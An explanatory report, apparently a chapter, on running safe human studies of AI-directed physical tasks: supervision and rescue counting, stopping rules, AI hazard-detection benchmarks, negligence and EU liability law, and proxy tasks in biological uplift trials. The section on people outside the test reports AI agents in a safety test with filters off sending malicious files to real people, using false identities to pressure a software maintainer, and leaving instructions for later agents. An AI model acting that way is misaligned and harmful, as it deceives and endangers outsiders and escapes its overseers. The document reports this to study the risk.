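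Supervision also gets harder as the AI gets faster. In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the robot tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model took about 12 minutes to finish work that had taken the Claude-assisted team 264 minutes. A person approving commands at that pace has little time to consider what each will do to a moving robot.

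### Counting rescues

Suppose twenty people fry onions under an AI's guidance and nobody gets hurt, but the supervisor has to turn off the heat for four of them. The team could truthfully report no injuries in twenty sessions, or drop the four interrupted sessions and report that the other sixteen ended safely. Both statements would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens in a home kitchen, where there is no supervisor.

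Tsai and colleagues write in their ethics statement that researchers should report outside intervention "as rescue rather than autonomous prevention." They are writing about robots, but their reasoning applies directly to tests where AI directs people. The AI-guided action failed in four of twenty sessions, and the supervisor prevented the consequences. The same rule should apply in a test of misuse. If a supervisor corrects a step and the participant then completes the task, counting it as a success credits the AI with the supervisor's skill.

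Careful supervisors step in early, so some of the four would have been fine if left alone, and a 20% rescue rate is not a 20% injury rate. The team can ask two people to watch the video, without knowing which group the participant was in, and judge what would probably have happened without the rescue. Those judgments will be uncertain, so the team should publish them next to the raw count of rescues. Tsai and colleagues similarly caution that measurements such as force, temperature and spillage are not direct evidence of human injury.

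Helping a struggling team can distort a comparison even when nobody is in danger. In Project Fetch, the team without Claude gave up too soon on the easiest way to connect to its robot. Anthropic discloses that the organizers gave this team a hint after watching it struggle. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished, and its advantage would probably have been larger without the hint.

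### Stopping rules

A supervisor decides when to end one session, but the team also needs rules for pausing the whole study. The team should write these rules before the first participant arrives, because people who have spent months on a study are bad at deciding halfway through that it is too dangerous. Sensible triggers include any injury that needs more than first aid, an unforeseen instruction that could cause serious harm, a failure of the camera or cut-off switch, and a set number of rescues.

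A stricter limit on rescues protects people sooner but also pauses more studies unnecessarily. The team can calculate this trade-off. For example, a rule might pause the study at the second rescue within the first twenty sessions. If the true rescue rate is 20%, the rule will trigger about 93% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will still trigger about 26% of the time, pausing a fairly safe study.

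Stopping early also biases the estimate. Suppose the team stops at the first rescue, however long that takes, and reports one rescue divided by the number of sessions. With a true rate $p$, the average of that estimate is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{-p \ln p}{1-p}$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions up to and including the first rescue. For $p = 0.05$ this gives about 0.16, three times the true rate, because the studies that stop very early produce very high estimates. None of this is a reason to keep going after someone nearly gets hurt. It is a reason to publish the stopping rule along with the result, so that readers can correct for it.

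### People outside the test

Bystanders have not consented and may not know a test is going on. In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, reached people who had nothing to do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed access to the open internet.

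In ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 actions outside the task, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Although this was a computer test, one agent tried to direct people outside it. It sent malicious files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code. It also used false identities to pressure a maintainer of a public software project. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

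AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed this instruction. It also had no monitoring built to watch the runs live. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and staff shut everything down within an hour. That response is quick for computer security but would be too slow in a kitchen, where the harm would be done long before. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is adding live monitoring that can block actions, and accepts that its own settings partly enabled the behavior. OpenAI, one of whose models took the other two actions, said that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use," according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). The open settings made the test more informative about what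 the models could do, but also less typical of how people use them and more dangerous to outsiders.

For a physical test, the equivalent precaution is to stop the AI from sending messages, placing orders or calling anyone outside the room. The team would then learn nothing about whether the AI would try to recruit outsiders, which was AISI's most important finding. Protecting people nearby is simpler and takes a closed room, a fire extinguisher and a rule that nobody eats the food. But a closed room excludes the interruptions of a home kitchen, such as toddlers and doorbells, which are part of why people get burned. To recover a little of that realism, the team can play a recorded doorbell when nothing is hot.

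### Whether an AI can share the supervision

Human supervisors are expensive and get tired, so a team might also want a model to monitor the camera feed. Whether this is wise depends on how well models detect physical danger.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark partly from US hospital injury reports, which come from a national system that samples about 100 emergency departments. AI models turned the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos, and five people labelled each one. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model under test must pick the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would change the risk.

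The three strongest models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Top models scored only 74% on judging the effect of an action and 66% on judging how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. These lower scores are the relevant ones here because an instruction to a participant is a proposed action. On video, accuracy in recognizing risks fell by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on timing, placing the last chance to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. That is respectable, but the model was judging finished clips, while a supervisor has to decide before seeing the outcome. The researchers had also removed clips on which the human raters disagreed widely about the timing.

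*PaSBench-Video* is closer to live supervision because its 13 models saw only past and current frames. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned at some point in 93.6% of the risky clips, but its first warning came at the right time and named the right danger in only 20%. The models did better on home clips than on road clips. Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of risky home clips and raised false alarms in 22.7% of safe ones. Across the models, the median well-timed first warning came 1.7 seconds before the accident. The benchmark's timings leave out the time a model needs to answer, which was a median of 3.5 seconds for the fastest model, so in live use many of the correct warnings would have arrived after the accident.

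The rate of false alarms depends partly on how the team words its request to the model. *From Sports to Safety* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 reported danger in 28% of safe sports clips when asked to describe the situation and in 59% when asked directly whether there was any danger. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, the figure rose from 13% to 88%. A supervisor who gets that many false alarms will soon start ignoring the warnings.

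Newer models have narrowed the gap with people. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, compared six current models with three human raters, mostly on dashcam footage. She scored how reliably a viewer's risk rating rose once a hazard appeared, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon trailed them by 0.06, and the other four models by 0.14 to 0.18. Claude Opus 5.5 erred toward caution, warning on 57% of clips a second before the marked onset of the hazard, compared with 25% for people. Kimi-K3.1-Pro warned on 59% half a second before the accident, compared with 84% for people. The raters could pause and replay the clips, which made their job easier than a live supervisor's, but pairs of them still disagreed on about 18% of decisions to warn, so when a session is stopped depends partly on who is supervising it.

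Robot makers already use models for some of this work. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robotics model halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that current benchmarks don't time safety responses end to end on real robots.

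For now, a model is best used as a second alarm that only the human supervisor hears, so that false alarms don't disturb the participant or warn her about the next step. It should also be a different model from the one giving the instructions, because a model that misreads a scene when giving instructions might misread it again when checking for danger.

### What a clean safety record proves

If a pilot study ends with no injuries, it is tempting to call the procedure safe. Suppose each participant has the same independent chance $p$ of injury. The probability that none of $n$ participants gets hurt is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would still happen one time in twenty:

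$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Participants, none injured | Upper bound on injury rate ($3/n$) | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% (exactly 13.9%) | 82% |
| 150 | 2% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

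A pilot with twenty people and no injuries is thus compatible with a procedure that injures one person in eight. If the true rate were one in a hundred, which would be alarming for a cooking assistant, four out of five such pilots would still have no injuries. An injury-free trial of 150 people, about the size of Hong and colleagues' study, would lower the bound to 2%, but in a product with a million users that could still mean 20,000 people hurt. Even after an injury-free trial of 3,000 people, far more than most laboratories could supervise one at a time, the product could still injure 1,000 users.

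Twenty people doing ten sessions each don't give the team 200 independent trials, because someone who holds a knife badly will probably do so every time. AI runs can also be linked, as in the AISI incident, where one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the pilot, including the presence of a supervisor. Twenty uninjured people with someone standing by the gas tap are very weak evidence that twenty people would be safe alone at home. Rescues are more common than injuries, so researchers can learn more from them in a small study. Three rescues among twenty participants give a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show a review board that the AI's guidance regularly gets people into trouble, which the injury count of zero would not have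 revealed.

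## Who is liable when someone is hurt

Suppose a university is testing whether a company's AI assistant gives dangerous instructions during household repairs. A participant is fitting a window box on the second floor of a house the university has rented for the study. The assistant tells her to rest the full box on the outside sill while she looks for a screw. The box slides, and she cuts her hand badly trying to catch it before it falls and breaks the shoulder of a man walking past.

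No court seems to have ruled on an injury in an AI-directed test, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases. In the United States, they would mostly argue about negligence, where the law varies by state.

### Negligence

An injured person who sues for negligence has to prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means the defendant had a legal obligation to take care not to harm them. Breach means the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or organization would have. Causation means the lack of care led to the injury, and damage means the person suffered a real loss, such as a hospital bill. If a box dropped during a test misses a passerby and does no harm, the passerby has no negligence claim, however careless the university running the test was.

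A well-known test for breach, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution ($B$) with the probability ($P$) and size ($L$) of the loss it would prevent. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

If the study had a 1% chance of dropping something on a passer-by, and a typical injury would cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $1,000, so closing the sidewalk for $200 would have been worth it. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but lawyers argue over a similar comparison.

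People only have to guard against harm they could reasonably foresee. A test of dangerous instructions is therefore awkward to defend, because the university's researchers predicted in their plan that the assistant might give such instructions. Nobody could have predicted the sentence about the sill, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and things can fall from a window when a novice works at it. A company testing the same assistant for helpfulness would have a better defence, at least until someone published evidence that the assistant gives bad advice.

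Foreseeing a danger isn't negligent in itself, since surgeons do it every day, but it means the university needed precautions that matched the danger, such as using a ground-floor window or an empty box. A written hazard analysis helps the university's defence if the team acted on it, but badly weakens that defence if the team filed it and went ahead without changing the test.

The university might also argue that the participant broke the chain of causation by choosing to put the box on the sill. A free and unexpected act by someone else can break that chain, but the study tested whether people would get such instructions and follow them, so it would be difficult to call her obedience unexpected.

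### What researchers owe to participants and bystanders

The best-known US decision on a researcher's duty is the Court of Appeals of Maryland's *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001). From 1993 to 1999, the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore studied cheaper ways to reduce lead dust in old houses. It compared five groups of 25 houses. In the three experimental groups, it capped repair spending at $1,650 to $7,000 per house, deliberately less than full removal would require. The researchers then measured the lead in the dust and in the blood of the young children living there.

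In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, children who had taken part in a study sued, and the trial court dismissed their claims before trial. The appeal court reversed the dismissal. It held that a consent agreement can create a "special relationship" that carries a duty of care, and that researchers normally have such a relationship with their subjects. It did not find the institute negligent, but allowed the cases to continue. Raker (2001), concurring, would not join the majority's opinion but agreed that the families had alleged enough facts to show a special relationship.

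In both the window-box study and the lead study, researchers left a known hazard partly in place because they were studying it. A Johns Hopkins review board had approved the lead study, but that did not stop the lawsuits, so the university running the window-box study can't expect IRB approval to protect it. The window-box participant's case is weaker in one respect, because she is an adult who could read the form and refuse, while the Baltimore participants were small children.

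The man on the sidewalk never agreed to take part, and the closest precedent for him is the Court of Appeals of Maryland's *Kennedy Krieger Inst., Inc. v. Partlow* (2018), which arose from the same lead study. Ashley Partlow was five when her two-year-old sister joined the study. She was too old to take part herself but lived in the same house, and the court held that the institute owed her a duty of care too. Stikeleather (2018), in *Partlow Decision Shows That Maryland Closely Guards Scope of Tort Defendants' Duty*, notes that the judges split 4–3 and that the majority had to expand existing law to reach this result.

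The majority kept the expansion narrow. It relied on several facts, including that the institute knew a child outside the study lived in the house, knew or should have known about the lead, and had decided how much of it to treat. The judges also stressed that they were not exposing researchers to an indeterminate class of plaintiffs. People who happen to walk under a window look much like such a class, but the housemate of a participant tested at home would be in a position much closer to Ashley's.

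The man probably doesn't need to rely on *Partlow*, though, because people who create a physical danger ordinarily owe care to anyone within its range. The university's study put a heavy box above a public sidewalk, whereas the institute in *Partlow* had not put the lead in the house.

### The university, the developer and the participant

The university would normally have to pay for its researchers' negligence, because employers are liable for what their employees do at work. It may also be at fault itself, for instance if nobody checked the windows before it rented the house. A state university may have immunity or a cap on damages.

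The developer is less directly involved in the accident, but a court could find it negligent if its own tests had shown that the assistant ignores people below a window and it released the assistant anyway. If the university had switched off the safety filters, the developer would argue that this caused the harm. That argument is weaker if the developer supplied the unfiltered version for the study. A contract between the two can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away the injured people's claims.

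The participant may also be liable to the man. Courts generally hold beginners to the ordinary standard of care, so being a novice is no excuse in itself. Her better defense is that a reasonable person in a supervised study would trust the organizers to have checked the task. Her carelessness could also reduce her own compensation. In Maryland, one of the few states where contributory negligence still bars a claim, she could recover nothing. A university that recruits novices because they don't recognize danger should at least promise to cover any claims against them.

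### Consent forms and compensation

Where the Common Rule applies, a consent form cannot protect the university from a negligence claim. Section 46.116(a)(6) of the eCFR text prohibits wording that makes participants waive "or appear to waive" their legal rights, or that releases the researcher, sponsor or institution from liability for negligence. A review board may let researchers change other parts of the form, but it cannot lift this prohibition. A company outside the Common Rule can ask participants to sign a waiver, but whether it is enforceable depends on the state, and it would not bind a bystander on the sidewalk who never signed it.

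The consent form still matters as evidence. If it warned the participant about falling objects, the university can argue that she accepted that risk. It would have more trouble arguing that she accepted the risk of an instruction the assistant had not yet written when she signed.

For riskier studies, the rule requires researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available for injuries, but they can offer none. An injured participant would then have to rely on her own health insurance or sue, and a lawsuit over a cut hand may cost more than it recovers.

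Germany's medicines law requires insurance for participants in drug trials. At least €500,000 must be available for each death or permanent incapacity to work, and the policy must pay even if nobody else is liable. The law wouldn't cover a test in which AI directs a physical task, such as work on a window box, but a university could buy similar cover voluntarily. Participants would then have less reason to sue.

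If the participant worked for the organization running the test and was hurt on the job, US workers' compensation would usually pay her medical bills and part of her lost wages without proof of fault. In exchange, she generally couldn't sue her employer for negligence, though she could still sue an outside developer. Whether volunteering for a study counts as work might be disputed, but the man's rights would be the same either way.

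### Product liability in Europe

In the European Union, both of them might also have a claim even if no one was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, so a study in 2027 that uses an older assistant could fall outside the new rules.

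Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive's recitals, its explanatory opening paragraphs, rule out two likely defenses. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

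Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules make this easier. A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as session logs, and presumes a defect if the developer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

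The developer could not reduce the man's compensation by blaming the participant, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. It could ask the court to reduce the participant's own compensation if she was at fault. It could not use a contract to exclude liability to either of them.

It is harder to say whether a bad instruction is a defect in the software. The new directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following a newspaper tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The court ruled, under the old directive, that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer would certainly cite that ruling, although an assistant that uses a camera view of the window to generate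 its next instruction seems much more like software in operation than like a printed tip.

Whether the directive covers a model under test depends on how the testers got it. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That defense fails for an assistant that the public can already buy. An unreleased one counts as put into service if the test was its first use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody paid. A company trying out its next product on volunteers might meet that definition, but a university doing pure research on a model it built itself probably wouldn't.

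Under the EU AI Act, approved real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, but only for the Act's own purposes. Article 60(9) makes the provider liable for damage during such testing "under applicable Union and national liability law." This gives the man no new right to compensation, and he still has to prove fault if national law requires it. Article 60a extends the same provision to national testing schemes for products such as cars. A household repair assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so the man would probably rely on the directive and ordinary national law anyway.

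### Crimes committed through unwitting people

The window box fell by accident, but in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook considers a crime that an AI agent organizes by hiring people who don't know what they are part of. The agent could split the plan into errands that are each legal, so that no worker sees the whole plan.

English law, which Krook mainly uses, calls workers who unknowingly help carry out a crime innocent agents. In one old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder. Responsibility passes to the person with the guilty intention. If an AI made the plan, there may be no such person. Software has no legal personhood and cannot form criminal intent, the user may have asked only for something lawful, and the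 developer may not have foreseen the crime.

Krook calls this a responsibility gap. He works through five scenarios, from an agent that exceeds a lawful request to a network of agents directing one another, and asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would each be liable. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one and no liability in nine. The other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence.

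The tally overstates the gap, because five of the nine outcomes are for the AI itself, counted once per scenario, and nobody expects software to be prosecuted. The other four are among fifteen outcomes for humans. A worker who knows about the crime can also be guilty in every scenario. Krook is right that a victim could be left with nobody to prosecute if the user, the developer and the worker were all innocent. But criminal law already leaves much unintended harm unpunished, and a victim can often get compensation through a civil claim, which doesn't require criminal intent.

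In a test, the gap is even smaller, because researchers chose the model, recruited the person and anticipated the instruction. If the man under the window had died, prosecutors could ask whether the team's carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. If researchers knowingly used an AI to steer an unwitting participant into an illegal act, they could be in Saunders's position, and a scientific motive would not generally excuse them. A team testing for this therefore has to check that the errands are lawful together as well as individually.

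Krook's proposed reforms would create new problems. He wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for users and workers where the risks are common knowledge. This could punish the people the innocent-agent rule protects. He also wants to make it an offense to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, but admits this could burden legitimate researchers. Research teams often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so such a law would need a research exemption. Legislators would then have to decide whether the exemption covered people like Mehta and Deshkumar, who studied RentAHuman without institutional backing.

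### What liability does to test designs

There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has changed AI-directed tests. The Maryland Hospital Association filed a brief supporting Kennedy Krieger in *Partlow*, so hospitals evidently cared how far the duty extended. The Court of Appeals of Maryland also listed the cost and availability of insurance among the factors in deciding whether a duty exists, but neither fact shows that anyone redesigned or abandoned a study.

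The rest of this section infers what lawyers would do from their incentives. A cautious university lawyer would probably want the window-box study moved to the ground floor, with a foam box, a closed-off yard and a commercial assistant with its filters on. Each change is sensible, but with all four the study would only measure how a filtered assistant guides people through a task with little risk. A company's lawyer might also prefer employees as participants, because workers' compensation limits their right to sue, even though employees know the product too well to represent the public.

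Liability could also make teams less candid about hazards. If a plaintiff can use a hazard analysis in court, someone on the team may suggest keeping it short, and a less thorough analysis makes the study more dangerous and its results harder to interpret. Fear of liability may also lead cautious institutions to leave the riskiest tests to small groups with no insurance and few assets. An injured participant could then win a case against such a group and collect nothing.

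Tests near members of the public will probably be dropped first. A team can count its participants, tell them the risks and let them decline, but it can't do the same for people on a sidewalk. Researchers are therefore likely to learn least about the harm that AI-directed people do to bystanders.

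## Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Review boards, safety officers and lawyers all tend to push a team to replace the dangerous task with a benign proxy task. This protects both participants and bystanders. However, the team must then argue that results from the proxy task apply to the dangerous one, and that argument can fail at several points.

### Building a proxy

Suppose a team wants to test whether an AI can guide a novice through replacing a ceiling lamp in an old house, without exposing anyone to mains voltage. The team first lists the skills the job takes: switching off the right circuit, checking that the wires are dead, working out which wire goes where, tightening the connections and closing the fitting. It then replaces the ceiling with a board on a table, and the mains with a 12-volt supply. If electricians say that beginners mostly go wrong when matching old wires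 to new terminals, the board keeps the faded, mismatched colors of an old house. Before anyone starts, the team decides what counts as success, for example that the lamp lights within forty minutes and every wire stays in place when a tester pulls on it with a set force.

A team studying a weapon would go through the same stages. The team would take its list of skills from a threat model, which describes who might attempt the harm and what money, tools and patience they have.

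For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to complete a common, harmless biology task over three days, as a proxy for a dangerous one. None had laboratory experience. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five had only the internet. From this work, the researchers conclude that a good proxy should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

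Under their strict safety standard, a task fails if its harmless materials become hazardous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them. This is the right standard when an AI improvises the instructions.

A task is "resolving" if almost nobody can do it without AI, which leaves room for the AI to make a difference. The Los Alamos task was too easy to be resolving. With two attempts allowed, three of the five people without AI completed all the stages, compared with four of the five with it. The gap was wider on the first attempt, when one person without AI and three with it succeeded. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices can do alone.

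Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest time limits, missing supplies or mislabeled samples as ways to make a task harder. These would lower the success rate, but a mislabeled sample mostly tests whether someone can diagnose a mistake, and an attacker may fail for other reasons.

A harmless task is representative only if it matches the threat model, including the equipment. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A team that tested only with simple tools would have missed this weakness. Splitting the task into parts lets people who fail one part still attempt the next, so the team can see where the AI helps.

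An objective measure leaves little to an observer's judgment, which mattered in the Los Alamos study. A chemical test found that only two of the five people working without AI, and three of the five working with it, had made the right product. In each group, one person had passed every stage but had not made the right product.

### Cooking and first aid

Recipes are convenient substitutes for dangerous tasks because they have clear steps and an obvious result. In their twelve-person study of tea, snack and tourniquet tasks, described earlier, Bellos and colleagues used Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset and filmed 144 sessions averaging just under five minutes. The tourniquet task stood in for treating a real wound on a battlefield.

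First attempts with the AI had the highest success rate but were also the slowest, averaging 187 seconds, compared with 144 with paper instructions and 106 unaided. An extra minute hardly matters when making a sandwich but might when treating a bleeding limb, and the success rate alone would not show the delay.

Bellos and colleagues also had each person do each task under all three conditions, in varying orders. People who had first done a task with the AI then succeeded unaided 67% of the time, more than three times the rate of people who tried it unaided first. Some of this improvement comes from practice. But a misuse study that tests only a single attempt could still understate the danger, since someone who intends harm can practice too, and may no longer need the AI by the time they act.

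In *User-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs for Activity Assistance* (2025), Verghese, Chen and colleagues had 18 participants carry out three cooking activities while wearing Aria, a device with cameras. They compared an assistant that converted camera footage into text for a language model to reason about with one that fed visual information into the model directly. The text-based approach did better both on recorded video and with the participants, but scores on recordings did not indicate how well an assistant would perform with a person. Bean and colleagues found something similar with medical advice.

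These studies used models that are now old, but results from *LifeEval* in March 2026 still showed significant gaps in real-time assistance. *LifeEval* is a benchmark of help with everyday tasks seen from the user's viewpoint, and it includes tests of whether a model can judge if an action is safe and feasible. It simulates the conversation between user and assistant, so it has the limitation that Verghese and colleagues identified.

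### The Active Site trial

The most thorough test of a proxy for a dangerous capability is the trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It ran from June to August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. It addressed the concern that AI could help an untrained person build a virus from its genetic sequence. The team divided that work into five laboratory tasks using low-risk materials and treated three as the core.

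The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no procedures, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

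Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol, and a biosafety committee reviewed it separately. All participants had safety training, and Active Site says trained safety officers watched them continuously. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before the team assigned them to groups. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent.

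An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, considered the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, which have an interest in how such a result looks. Hong and colleagues disclose this and state that the funders had no authority over the design. Because the board could authorize publication, it would still be more convincing without the funders' representatives.

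Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate.

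Results on the individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The team also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

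Hong and colleagues then combined the results in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the core sequence. The team ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It is still the best summary of the trial because it uses the many partial successes that the headline figure leaves out. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

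### Expected and observed completion

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Almost all of them expected more people to finish than did.

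| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate group, although they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to rely on expert opinion alone when deciding whether a proxy is hard enough.

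The low completion rates also weakened the trial statistically. Its proxy task was too hard to reveal much about AI, whereas the Los Alamos one was too easy. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, where power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Using the completion rate they observed without AI, they calculated a power of only 36% if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and 73% if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed that improvement nearly two times out of three.

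Another trial could correct for that, but it would be slow. In a commentary published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the original trial's researchers reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The researcher still thinks cost is a smaller obstacle than finding people able to run such studies, since developing a leading biology benchmark can cost even more.

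Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR's commentary therefore proposes trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker benchmarks used for each new model measure the right thing. This assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has released a model's weights for anyone to download.

### What the trial left out

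Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. They explain only some of these choices, so parts of the following table are inferences from the design.

| Omitted | Reason |
|---|---|
| A dangerous virus | Safety. Active Site used a simpler virus that naturally cannot reproduce by itself. |
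| Joining the steps into one procedure | Mainly safety. The team lists the separation of the tasks among its precautions against risk. It also let people work on several tasks at once. |
| Acquiring materials | Probably practicality, because deliveries would have used up much of the eight weeks. Ethics would also be a problem if novices had to mislead suppliers. |
| Setting up a laboratory | Probably practicality, since 153 people could not each equip one. Safety would also rule out improvised laboratories without supervisors. |
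| The full difficulty of some tasks | Probably practicality, given the limited time. |

With a larger budget, a team could restore some of what was left out for practical reasons, for instance by having participants plan purchases and then place orders with a supplier who knows about the study. The team still could not use the dangerous virus or let participants complete a dangerous procedure from start to finish.

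The team added other restrictions to make it easier to attribute a difference in results to the AI. Participants could not study the tasks at home, and the team blocked email and messaging during sessions so that nobody could ask an expert for help. These rules also made the setting less realistic, because people outside a study can read about a task in their own time or call a friend who knows more.

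### Whether the result still stands

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning that their predictions for the 2025 results had been too high, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made cautious predictions for a repeat: 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

A reanalysis of the trial gives reason to expect a larger change. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI to find out where the participants went wrong. They focused on a core task in which people had to choose the right components from a list and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle.

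But many of the 56 participants had requested several components, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people combined suitable components with a suitable method. The success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the original 21% (12 of 56). Incorrect advice from the AI contributed to many of the failures, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

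Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request components. If all of them had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly a third of the group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the AI's errors may also have been better with their hands, but it is well above the 18% that Active Site reports for the group without AI.

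Evidence from 2026 points in the same direction, though none of it replaces a trial. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought the model still could not replace the rare experts needed for new weapons.

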